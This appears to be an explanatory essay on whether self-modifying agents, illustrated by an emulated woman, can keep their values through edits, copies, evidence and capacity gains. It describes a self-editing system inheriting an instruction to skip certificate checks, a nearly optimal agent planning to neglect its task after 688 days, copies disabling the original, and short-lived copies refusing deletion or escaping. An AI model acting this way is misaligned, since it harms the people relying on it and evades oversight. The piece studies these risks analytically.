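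More rounds of improvement don't necessarily remove an inherited fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one program edits both its own editing method and a second program that carries out tasks. Some of the tasks involved self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has confirmed. The editing program added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which normally confirm a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of editing on tasks without the certificate problem. The experiment concerns a security flaw rather than a change of values.

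### Gradual drift

Values may also change through small edits, none of which counts as a failure on its own. Suppose the weight the woman gives to other people's interests is 1 at its present strength and would be 0 if she no longer cared about them. Each edit moves this weight by a small amount s. If the movements are random and equally likely to be up or down, they partly cancel. The square of their total contains a term s² for each edit, plus products of movements from different edits, which average zero. After n edits, the average square of the total is therefore ns², and the typical distance from the starting point is s√n.

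A bias, meaning a tendency to move in the same direction every time, doesn't cancel at all. A bias of b per edit adds up to bn. Suppose that the random error in each edit is 0.0001 and the bias is a downward movement of 0.000001. The bias is a hundred times smaller, but it overtakes the random error after 10,000 edits:

| Number of edits | Typical random movement | Movement from bias |
|---|---|---|
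| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 |

After a million edits, the random errors have typically changed her concern for other people by a tenth, while the bias has removed it completely.

She couldn't find this bias by inspecting edits one at a time or by comparing each version with the one before, because the random error in each edit is a hundred times larger than the bias. Comparing herself with her original would work better. After 40,000 edits, the bias has reduced the weight by 0.04, while random errors have typically moved it by 0.02, so a careful comparison could give her some warning while most of her concern for others is still intact.

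Such a bias can arise in ordinary ways. Suppose she likes edits that speed up her thinking, and the quickest way to do that is often to spend a little less time considering how other people feel. She could make each edit carefully and without malice, and still keep choosing edits that tend to reduce her attention to other people's feelings.

### When is a single change worth its risk?

A very small risk may still be too large if the benefit is trivial. Let g be what the woman gains if the change turns out faithful and l what she loses if it doesn't, both measured by her present values, and let declining be worth 0. On average, accepting is worth (1 − p)g − pl. This is positive when g is greater than p(g + l), so she should accept if

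p < g / (g + l).

If she stands to gain 1 and lose 99, she should accept a risk below 1 per cent. If she stands to lose a million instead, the limit is about 1 in a million. The rule assumes that she loses nothing by declining. If she would lose c by declining, perhaps because an illness in her simulated brain is getting worse, the limit rises to (g + c)/(g + l).

Now suppose she is offered 1,000 changes in a row, each with a risk of 0.9 per cent, and treats each as a chance to gain 1 or lose 99. She accepts every one, since each is worth 0.1 on average, but she has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of getting through all 1,000 without a loss.

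Part of the trouble is that she used the wrong figure for the loss. Suppose everything she cares about is worth 99 at the start, each faithful change adds 1, and an unfaithful change destroys all of it. After one success she has 100 to lose, and after two she has 101. The limit on the risk she should accept falls as she has more to lose, and after 12 changes it drops below 0.9 per cent. If she stops there, she has about a 90 per cent chance of still having her values.

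Even with the loss corrected, the rule doesn't always lead her to stop. Suppose that each change carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying everything she has, and otherwise is faithful and increases its value by 2 per cent. Her gains now grow as fast as her stake, so the highest risk the rule allows stays just below 2 per cent, and she accepts every change. After 1,000 changes, the average result is about 17,000 times what she started with. But she has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of ending up with anything, in which case she has about 400 million times her starting value.

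Someone who only wants the highest average should take this gamble. The woman may reasonably refuse it, since she set out to keep her values and would almost certainly lose them under this plan. She might also doubt that anything she cares about could become 400 million times better. If there is a ceiling on how good things can get, her gains must eventually shrink, and she will then stop if she follows the rule. If there is no ceiling, she has to limit the risk of the whole series, because testing each change separately won't limit it.

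### Agents that fall slightly short of ideal

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goals, assuming that it always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices are only close to the best. It uses the same model, in which utility is at most 1 at each step, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent is called an ε-optimiser if its choice gives an expected total within ε of the best available.

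They found that a small initial shortfall permits a very large one later. Standing at step t and looking ahead, the agent may on average have lost as much as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

compared with what its first policy would have achieved from there. The proof takes a few lines. From the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ, because the agent discounts the future. The initial guarantee says that this discounted amount is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is there because no agent can lose more than everything.

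Suppose the pond program earns 1 for each day it looks after the fish, γ is 0.99, and ε is 0.1. The most it can expect is 100, so it must start within 0.1 per cent of the maximum. The permitted loss grows to about 0.27 after 100 days, about 15 after 500, and all 100 after about 690. In an example adapted from the paper, the program could care for the fish perfectly for 688 days, replacing its policy with a new one each day, and then neglect them for ever. Discounted to the first day, the neglect loses slightly less than 0.1, so the plan qualifies as nearly optimal.

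The permitted loss grows exponentially because discounting makes the initial guarantee constrain later behaviour less and less. The mistakes do not multiply as they do in the compounding formula. An agent that really cares so little about the distant future has lost almost nothing by its own standards. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with agents whose designers do care about the distant future and added discounting for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation. With γ at 0.9 instead of 0.99, the agent in the example could lose everything after about 44 steps.

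Agents with imperfect knowledge fare better if they choose perfectly given what they believe. If an agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues prove similar fixed limits for an agent with inaccurate beliefs about its environment and for one that discounts the future too heavily. These agents never adopt a policy they judge to be worse, and their standards are nearly correct, so modifying themselves adds nothing to their initial error. The resulting loss can still be large. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the agent's probabilities permits a loss of up to 18 out of 100.

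If the woman misjudges an edit, in this model that counts as a poor choice, the kind of error whose effects can grow. The agent's beliefs cover only what its environment will do, so the results about imperfect beliefs don't apply to mistakes about its successor. When ε is 0, the model reproduces the result for ideal agents, except in situations that have no chance of arising. But a nearly ideal agent is not guaranteed to nearly keep its goals.

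The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves depends on what we require of those agents. A fixed policy can also contain an instruction to neglect the fish after day 688. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by requiring the fixed policy to stay within ε of the best in every situation. Self-modification adds danger because an agent's first policy can meet that requirement while its later policies don't.

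The theorem describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform so badly. They assume that nobody corrects the agent and that it can change itself in any way at any time. They also put a strict limit on the size of its errors, whereas a real agent might make mostly tiny errors and an occasional large one. They don't assume that the agent knows it is fallible. Telling it might make it more cautious, but Tětek and colleagues point out that it would be prone to the same mistakes when reasoning about its own mistakes.

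### Mistakes that affect every later decision

Steinhardt claimed that people predict their own behaviour well enough. Another commenter under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* replied that reasonable reliability is enough only if one failure doesn't ruin all the other predictions. Steinhardt answered that people go on making correct predictions after they have made wrong ones, and that an agent would probably not last long if a single wrong prediction could throw it into disarray.

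The commenter then said that a person usually predicts what she would do in one particular situation. If she is wrong, her overall behaviour can still be roughly what she expected. But an agent that edits its own decision method has to predict how the edit will affect what it does in every later situation, so a mistake can lead to bad decisions in all of them.

Suppose the woman will make 1,000 decisions. If she has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, she will make about 10 bad decisions. If she instead makes one edit with a 1 per cent chance of corrupting all her decisions, the average number of bad decisions is also 10, although the damage is much less evenly spread. Repeated edits are worse on average because the risk accumulates. After 100 such edits, there is a 63 per cent chance that she has corrupted every later decision, while someone who makes isolated mistakes still gets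 99 per cent of decisions right.

Steinhardt's answer is right about people, who survive many mistakes. But they survive partly because they notice that something has gone wrong, or because other people tell them, and the faculties they use to notice it are still intact. An edit to the woman's decision method may damage those faculties too, so it can lower her chance of repair in the earlier calculation while making repair necessary. Also, no human mind has gone through anything like a billion successive changes, so human experience can't show that human judgement is good enough for them.

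Later in the thread, Fallenstein tried again to identify where they disagreed. She claimed only that ordinary human reasoning could not make an agent sure enough of each change, not that it runs into the logical limits MIRI was studying. She asked whether Steinhardt thought there was probably a safe enough way of reasoning that was closer to human thought than to formal proof. He said this was essentially his view, with some hedges. Fallenstein could imagine such a method existing but did not think it very likely, and she wondered how anyone would find it.

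## Can an agent safely accept changes that do nothing, or that only add knowledge?

Since small risks add up quickly, the emulated woman should begin with the safest changes. Two kinds look promising. A no-op, such as a move to equivalent hardware, leaves all of the agent's decisions unchanged. An observation changes the agent's beliefs by adding evidence, but leaves its values and methods alone.

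A change that does nothing brings no gain of its own, so an agent needs some outside reason to make it, such as a chip that is wearing out. The only benefit is then avoiding the harm of staying as it is. Under the earlier rule for a single change, the agent should move only if the probability of losing its values is less than that harm divided by the harm of losing them.

### Restarts, new hardware and copies

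| Change | What stays fixed | What check shows it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The program and the saved memory | Matching checksums before and after | The save left something out |
| Move to equivalent hardware | The result of every instruction | The same inputs, replayed on both machines, give the same states | Rounding, timing or device software differs |
| Exact copy | Code and memories | Matching checksums | The copy's goals refer to the copy |
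| New subroutine with the same outputs | The output for every input | A proof, or a test of every input if there are few | Speed, memory use or side effects differ |

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file. With a good 256-bit checksum, an accidental change to the file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the number the same, far below the 1 in 10 billion she needs for a billion changes. But a checksum can't show whether the file was complete when it was saved. If the save records the strength of every connection in her brain but omits the signals travelling along them, the checksums will match and she may wake up with something like a concussion. To catch this, she could let one version run without interruption, restart another from the save, give both the same inputs and compare them.

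The same kind of replay works for new hardware, though the two machines' results may differ slightly. Suppose two machines round every result to three digits. One adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. The other adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8, then adds that to 100 and gets 101. In a simulated brain, a difference this small might grow until she orders tea instead of coffee, so the move is not strictly a no-op. She could reasonably accept it if the two machines differ no more than two runs on the old machine would with different random noise, and if the differences aren't consistently biased in any direction.

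*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) gives some formal support for ignoring the hardware itself. In its model of learning, a change of hardware matters only if it changes the set of hypotheses the agent can reach. Switching to equivalent hardware doesn't change that set, so it doesn't affect the model's guarantees about learning, though those guarantees don't cover the agent's values.

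A worse fault, such as incompatible device software, could stop her from running at all. Someone else can then move her back to the old machine if she hasn't wiped it.

### Replacing a sorting routine

The woman keeps a list of people she knows, and a subroutine sorts it by the date she last spoke to each of them. It uses bubble sort, which goes through the list repeatedly and swaps adjacent entries that are in the wrong order. She would like to use merge sort instead, which splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then combines them by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front entries should come first.

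She can prove that the outputs will be equal without testing any lists. If all the dates are different, only one arrangement of the list is in order, so the two routines must agree if each returns all the original items in order. Bubble sort only swaps neighbours, so it never adds or removes an item. Its first pass carries the largest item to the end, the second carries the next largest to the place before it, and so on until the list is in order. For merge sort, a list of one item is already in order. If two halves are in order, the smallest item left is always at the front of one of them, so taking that item each time produces a combined list in order. The same argument applies to lists of any length built up this way. Testing can't give the same assurance, because there are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possible lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

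If two people have the same date, however, more than one order is correct. A merge sort that breaks ties differently could put Bob ahead of Alice, and a woman who always phones whoever is at the top would then phone Bob. So she also needs to prove that both routines keep people with equal dates in their original order, which she can write them to do. The proof has to cover the actual code, because a programming mistake can break a sound method. For example, adding two positions in a long list can produce a number too large for the computer to store.

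Even with equal outputs, the routines use very different amounts of time:

| Items in the list | Comparisons in a full bubble sort | Most comparisons in a merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 |
| 1 million | about 500 billion | about 19 million |

At a billion comparisons a second, bubble sort takes more than eight minutes to sort the longer list, and merge sort takes about a fiftieth of a second. But the usual merge sort needs memory for a second list as long as the original, while bubble sort needs room for only one extra item. On a machine whose memory is nearly full, merge sort could crash on a list that bubble sort would have finished.

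These differences can change what she does. If another part of her mind stops after waiting one minute for the list, the old version of her never phones anyone from a list of a million, but the new version does. The replacement is then a gain in capacity, like faster hardware, and she has to judge it as one. To treat it as a no-op, she must also show that nothing else in her depends on the routine's speed or memory use.

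An agent that requires a proof for every change may reject even this one, because the simplest such rule also requires the agent to prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted.

### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. This seems to imply that nobody can check such changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem concerns what a program computes rather than how it is written. A checker can easily find out whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but no checker can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly, because that depends on the program's behaviour.

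The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker could always determine whether a program sorts correctly, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that runs M on that input, discards the result and then sorts its list. The new program sorts correctly exactly when M stops, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting step. Checking the new program would therefore show whether M stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M and every input.

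*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea behind Turing's proof in a form closer to the woman's problem. Suppose somebody claims to have a program that recognises every well-behaved AI system. An adversary can build a system that contains this checker and runs it on the system's own code. The system then behaves badly if the checker approves and well if it disapproves, so the checker is wrong either way.

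The theorem also applies to changes that do nothing. Computing the same thing as the agent's present sorting routine is a property of a program's behaviour, so no program can recognise every harmless replacement.

But the woman doesn't need a checker that works for every program, because she chooses which changes to propose and can choose ones that are easy to reason about. Her checker can also answer "not proved", and she then drops the proposal. She will lose some good changes this way, since Rice's theorem guarantees that no checker can prove them all, but the theorem doesn't make any particular proof impossible. Melo and colleagues similarly point out that a designer can start from a few parts and a few ways of combining them, prove that all of these preserve the desired property, and build an unlimited number of systems that are certain to have it.

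*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working program that handles changes to itself this way. The program is an interpreter, which runs other programs and can alter its own rules for running them. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but a small trusted checker accepts it only with a machine-checked proof that it extends the old rules without disturbing them. One proposal was to let a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepted it, and (+ 1 2) still gave 3. The checker rejected a proposal to double every numerical result, because that change would turn the 3 into a 6 and so could not be proved harmless.

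Gumbau Mezquita reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by applying Rice's theorem to self-modification. He proves that, under certain conditions, no program can determine for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety. He infers that a certificate of safety can last only once the system computes the same function for ever, which would leave only no-ops. This goes further than his theorem supports. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but a system can still prove that a particular change is safe. Amin's interpreter computes something new when it starts treating numbers as multiplication, and it has a proof that its old results survive. The woman can prove that her address list stays in order because she can define "in order" exactly, but neither example includes a formal statement of anything like a person's values.

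### When an exact copy wants something else

A copy can match the original in every bit and still have a different goal. Peter Salib imagines a machine that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. It builds a second machine with the same objective. The second machine gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the two compete for steel. Salib's second machine is more capable than the original, which makes it more dangerous, but they would compete even if they were equally capable.

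Suppose an agent values only the paperclips it makes itself, and there is enough steel for 100. Alone, it makes all 100. If it shares the steel equally with an exact copy, it makes 50, so its score falls by half although the total number of paperclips is unchanged. The copy could also raise its own score from 50 to 100 by disabling the original. If the original valued all paperclips equally, sharing with the copy would not lower its score, and with plenty of steel the two could make 200.

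The trouble comes from the words "this machine", which refer to whichever machine is running the code. The original could replace them in the copy with its own serial number. The copy would then work to increase the original's output, but it would no longer be an exact copy, so its checksum would not match. For goals like this one, a builder has to choose between copying the code and copying the goal.

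A machine whose goal mentions its serial number has the opposite problem. If it copies its code to a new chip with a new number and then deletes itself, nothing will be left to make the paperclips it cares about. So moving to equivalent hardware may not be a no-op for this machine, even if the new hardware reproduces its calculations perfectly.

Many human wishes have the same form as the first machine's goal. If the woman wants a certain novel to exist, she can welcome a copy of herself as a collaborator, but if she wants to be the one who writes it, the copy is a competitor who already knows the plot. They may also both want the same house and the same husband. Before she makes a copy that will run beside her, she should check which of her aims contain "I" or "my" and decide who gets what. That agreement may not hold, since each copy may later feel that the other got the better share.

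### Why free evidence is worth having

An observation can change what the woman does next, so it is not a no-op, but it leaves her policy unchanged. After seeing the evidence, she knows more but has the same values and the same way of choosing.

I. J. Good, who also described the self-improving machine mentioned at the start, proved in 1967 that such an agent can expect free evidence to help, or at least do no harm. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a proof that Leonard Savage published in 1954.

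Suppose an observation has several possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, with probabilities P(E₁), P(E₂) and so on. Write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of an act A once the agent has seen the result E. Let B be the act it would choose without looking. Choosing without looking is worth

P(E₁) EU(B | E₁) + P(E₂) EU(B | E₂) + …

If the agent looks first, it will choose the best act for whichever result it sees. Looking is therefore worth

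P(E₁) × [best EU given E₁] + P(E₂) × [best EU given E₂] + …

After any result, the best available act is at least as good as B, because B is still available. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, so the second total is at least as large as the first. The agent gains something unless B remains a best choice after every result that could occur.

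For example, suppose the woman can accept an offer equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, or turn it down for 0. Without evidence, both choices are worth 0 on average. If she can first find out for certain whether the offer is good, she will accept it half the time and gain 10, and otherwise turn it down. Finding out therefore raises her average gain from 0 to 5.

Imperfect evidence helps less. Suppose a test gives the right answer with probability q, where q is at least one half. A favourable result then makes the offer worth 10q − 10(1 − q). She sees a favourable result half the time, so the test is worth 10q − 5, which is 3 if the test is right 80 per cent of the time and 0 if it is no better than a coin toss.

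Even a good test is worthless if no result would change her decision. If she already thinks it 90 per cent likely that the offer is good, accepting is worth 8 on average. After an unfavourable result from the 80 per cent test, she would still think it about 69 per cent likely, and accepting would still be worth nearly 4, so she would accept whatever the result.

The theorem is about the average outcome, as judged before looking, so the 80 per cent test will sometimes lead her to reject a good offer, and she may then wish she had never looked. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that leaves some doubt about what the agent has seen, such as a glimpse of a card in poor light.

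Good's argument only requires the woman to know that her better-informed self will choose well by her present values, not to predict what that self will decide. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a similar view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He argues that an agent that estimates things as well as people do can estimate the value of a version of itself that has made more observations, just as it would estimate anything else.

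### When evidence does harm

Good's proof assumes that gathering evidence takes no time or resources, that the agent updates correctly on everything it learns, and that knowing the answer doesn't change how good each act is. All of these assumptions can fail with real evidence.

Other people may choose what the woman sees. Suppose the offer has only a 40 per cent chance of being good, so that accepting is worth −2 on average and she ought to decline. The seller always finds a favourable report to show her. If she takes it for an honest test that is right 80 per cent of the time, she will raise her estimate to about 73 per cent, accept, and lose 2 on average. If she had asked how the seller picked the report, she would have realised that he would have shown her a favourable one whether or not the offer was good, so it was not evidence either way. Because she is an emulation, a hostile file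 that appears only to give her information could also exploit a flaw in the software that reads it and rewrite part of her mind.

Honest evidence can also hurt someone who handles it badly. Suppose an offer is equally likely to be worth +10 or −60. After one favourable report from the 80 per cent test, accepting is worth −4 on average, so she should still decline. But if she hears the same report from two friends and counts it twice, she will think the offer 94 per cent likely to be good, value it at about +6 and accept, whereas without any report she would have declined and lost nothing.

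Knowledge can spoil the thing an agent wanted. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but she can first read a summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her unspoilt and 3 spoilt, and the biography is worth 6. If she reads the summary, the best she can get falls from 10 to 6. Wheeler describes the usual reply, which is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, here the loss of suspense. This reply saves the theorem, but the woman still has to find the hidden downsides herself.

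Schwarz gives another case, in which looking out of the window to check for rain lowers your expected winnings. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in a white box if she didn't, and you think the two equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on your present estimate. Someone who treats the prediction as already settled will therefore prefer not to look. The case is relevant to emulations because one whose code other people can read is unusually easy to predict.

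Learning and valuing are also hard to separate in a human mind. The woman stores her values in the same memories and habits that her experiences alter. If she watches thousands of hours of film about cruelty to understand it, cruelty may come to bother her less, even though the films contained no argument that it should. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only her beliefs have changed.

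### When a discovery breaks the concepts

True evidence, correctly handled, can still leave an agent unsure what its goal means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or ontology. If such an agent adopts a better model, its old goal may not be well defined in the new one, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

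This undermines Good's proof because the proof needs a utility for every act in every possible state of the world, and some of those utilities are missing after a crisis.

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensations, whose form stays the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent may tamper with its evidence, which Hibbard also wanted to prevent. De Blanc instead looks for a way to translate old goals into new models.

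He tests his method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and wants to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five cells. de Blanc's program searches for a translation between the two models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible, both about what the agent will see and about what its movements will do. In the best translation from ten runs, the five cells correspond to the old ones as follows:

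| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore stand in the fifth cell, which is what most people would expect. But the example is easy, because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end in both models. If it had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the translation would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the third about a half. The agent could act on these numbers, but its original goal doesn't imply that half a point is the right score for the third cell.

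de Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for a simple class of models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and movements stay the same. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

People often do this without noticing when they stretch a word to fit a new case. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives the example of an AI system that keeps learning and concludes that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. If its goal is to protect humans, it now protects those minds as well, although nobody edited the goal.

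The emulated woman could face such a crisis early. She has promised to look after a friend, also an emulation, and learns that the friend has become three people who all remember the promise. She may owe it to each of them, to the three together, or only to the one who still lives in the friend's old house. She can't work out what her promise meant by learning more about the three, because she made it assuming that her friend would always be one person.

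### What the woman can accept

None of these works ranks the changes for a reasoner of human ability, so the ranking here is an inference from them.

Restarts and moves to equivalent hardware are the safest changes. The agent should accept them when she has a reason to, once she has matched checksums and run a replay, and with the old version kept somewhere she can't erase. Unlike with more ambitious changes, she knows exactly what the result should be, so any unexplained difference counts as a fault. Christiano argues that a bug is unlikely to leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it aims at. This is his judgement, not a measurement, but it is most plausible for a change that was supposed to alter nothing.

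The agent can replace a subroutine if a machine-checked proof covers its outputs, its side effects, and its use of time and memory. If the proof doesn't cover time and memory, she should treat the replacement as a gain in capacity. If a copy will run beside her, she should review her goals that contain "I" or "my" as well as verify the copy with a checksum, and she should assume that some rivalry will remain.

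She can accept ordinary observations by default, and she has good reason to seek them out because, unlike a change that does nothing, they let her do better by her values. She should ask who selected the evidence, count each source once, and open files from strangers in a separate program that can't write to her mind. She should take more care with long exposure to something disturbing than with a fact she can read in a minute, and she could compare her reactions afterwards with those of a copy that stayed away.

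If a discovery shows that one of her concepts doesn't match reality, she should still accept the discovery. She can check whether a proposed reinterpretation of the concept gives the same answers as before in all the old cases, and put off any irreversible action that depends on its answers in new cases. Her three friends could help her decide what the promise should mean now, though each of them has an interest in the answer.

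## How much extra capacity can an agent safely take on?

The changes that the emulated woman can accept most easily won't make her much more capable. For that she needs capacity gains, which are increases in speed, memory, tools or search meant to leave her values unchanged. When Peter Salib argued that AI systems would decline to improve themselves, several readers replied that he had overlooked such gains. One of them imagined being an emulation who would happily accept faster processors, more memory and a better network connection, and would even connect a calculator or a search engine to their brain, but would hesitate to change the core algorithms of their thinking.

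Salib agreed that some gains carry less risk, and that a slightly faster processor probably wouldn't change an agent's goals. But he said it is hard to know which gains are harmless, and he thought the safer ones were less likely to transform what an agent can do.

Neither of them ranked the gains, so the order below is an inference based on how much of the result the woman can check before she relies on it.

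| Gain | What she can check beforehand | How it could still change what she does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool | Its answers, one at a time | She relies on it where it is wrong |
| More memory | That her old memories are intact | Different things come to mind |
| More speed | That each step of her thinking is the same | She lives longer between outside events |
| Short-lived copies | That each copy starts out exactly like her | A copy refuses to stop |
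| Wider search | A small sample of the plans it finds | It finds plans that she misjudges |
| Richer models | How well they predict new cases | They fit the past without predicting the future |

### Tools and memory

A calculator is easy to judge because so little passes between it and the woman. She sends it a sum and gets back a number, which she can check against a second calculator. If it goes wrong, she can unplug it. A search engine is harder to check because whoever ranks its results chooses which evidence she sees. She should judge a tool that can write to her memory as an edit to her mind rather than as an outside tool.

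Even a perfect tool may affect a person's choices, because she may start to favour whatever it handles well. With a calculator always at hand, she might compare two hospitals by their cost per patient and stop asking how they treat people.

Extra memory is safest when the woman can consult it like a diary. If she wires it into her own recall, it will change what she thinks about. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long lists years after hearing them but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. The woman might forgive people less easily if every insult stayed as vivid as it was on the day. Checksums would confirm that her old memories were intact, but they wouldn't detect this change in how she treats people.

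### Would running faster change her?

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about a future society of emulations, thinks that speeding up every part of a brain in the same proportion should plainly work. He has a good case for emulations, because the computer calculates each state of an emulation's brain from the one before. If a faster computer goes through the same steps in the same order, every neuron fires at the same point relative to every other, and the emulation can confirm this by replaying the same inputs on both machines. An emulation cut off from the outside world couldn't tell that anything had changed.

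Another commenter objected that the brain has no central clock. Neurons keep time through their own firing, and speeding them up might make it harder to learn from the real world. A uniform speed-up keeps the intervals inside her brain in proportion, but it makes outside events seem further apart to her. Suppose she learns to connect two events only if they occur within one second of each other in her own time. At normal speed, she hears a glass smash half a second after it slips from her hand. At ten times normal speed, that gap lasts five seconds for her, and she may never connect the slip with the smash. She can avoid this by slowing down whenever she deals with the physical world.

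Salib also raises a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that slowing down for such moments wouldn't address. Bostrom expects an emulation that runs many thousands of times faster than a human brain to behave very differently from the person it came from. At 10,000 times normal speed, a day in the outside world would last about 27 years for the woman, and a friend's one-second pause before answering would last nearly three hours. She would probably come to prefer digital work and the company of equally fast minds. Salib adds that speed could affect a goal directly if the agent had come to care about how it manages its own computing resources.

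Hanson and Bostrom may both be right, because Hanson is concerned with whether the brain would still function and Bostrom with what its owner would do with so much time. The main benefit of speed is extra time to think, which also changes people. Few people keep the same priorities for 27 years. Extra speed also gives her friends fewer chances to notice a change. If they check on her once a week, she lives through two weeks between checks at double speed, and almost two years at 100 times normal speed.

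The woman could therefore reasonably double her speed, especially since she can reverse the change at any time. She could also use much higher speeds in short bursts. At 10,000 times normal speed, a burst of 8.6 seconds gives her a day to think about an emergency, and should change her no more than a day alone normally would.

Hanson also considers it a good bet that a brain would still work with more neurons, if each region grew in the same proportion. But this is harder to specify than a speed-up. A hundred neurons that all connect to one another have 9,900 one-way connections, and 200 have 39,800, so each neuron receives about twice as many signals. Somebody has to decide whether to weaken the signals, make the neurons harder to trigger or remove some connections. No replay can show which choice is right, because the larger brain has no earlier states to match.

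### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed testing a change to the human brain by asking why, if it would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. For example, some drugs are meant to improve memory by increasing the effect of acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. If more acetylcholine had only benefits, the brain would presumably make more of it. The drugs may therefore have a hidden drawback, such as making people remember things that are better forgotten.

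A proposed change can pass the test if the question has a good answer. One possible answer is that the change's drawbacks matter less than they used to. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which mattered a lot when food was scarce, but an emulation can buy electricity. Another is that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what a person wants. A change that made the woman a better mathematician but less interested in having children would have died out, though she might welcome it.

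Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. Babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal, which limited brain size until surgeons could deliver babies safely by Caesarean section. Hanson makes this kind of argument for speed. Evolution had to build brains from slow cells, so the fact that nobody thinks 100 times faster doesn't suggest that thinking faster would be harmful.

The test is useful for finding hidden drawbacks, but it is a poor guide to whether a change preserves the woman's values. A change that passes may leave her healthy and clever while altering what she cares about, since evolution never selected people for keeping the particular values she has now. The test also becomes less informative as she makes more changes, because the parts of a brain depend on one another and none of them evolved in the brain she would have after 50 edits.

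### Short-lived copies

Another of Salib's readers suggested that an agent could make copies of itself to work in parallel, delete each one after a short time or when it finished its task, and forbid copies of copies. This would limit drift because every copy starts from the original. Suppose the woman has 100 days of work to do. If she does it all herself, random changes in her values typically add up to 10 times one day's drift, and a consistent bias adds up to 100 times. If 100 copies each work for a day, none of them drifts by more than a day's worth.

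The copies bring other risks. Each one shares her wish to go on living, and may feel differently about the plan once it is the one due for deletion. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to escape, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies tries is about 63 per cent. The copies' reports also influence her, so a mistake they all share can still affect what she does. She would also have to decide whether it is right to create people who live for a day. The reader who suggested the scheme claimed only that an agent facing competition or the threat of shutdown would probably accept it, not that it was free of risk.

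### How a wider search can lead to worse choices

If an agent knows exactly what every option is worth, having more options can't make its choice worse. It can still choose whatever it would have chosen before, so it will switch only to something better. (Other people can make extra options harmful, as when a clerk who is able to open the safe becomes worth threatening.)

An agent that can only estimate what its options are worth doesn't have this protection. The option that looks best is often one the agent has overrated, and comparing more options makes a large overestimate more likely. Suppose every option is actually worth 0, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the estimate for the best-looking option is too high by an average of about 1.5 if the agent compares 10 options,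 2.5 if it compares 100, and 3.2 if it compares 1,000.

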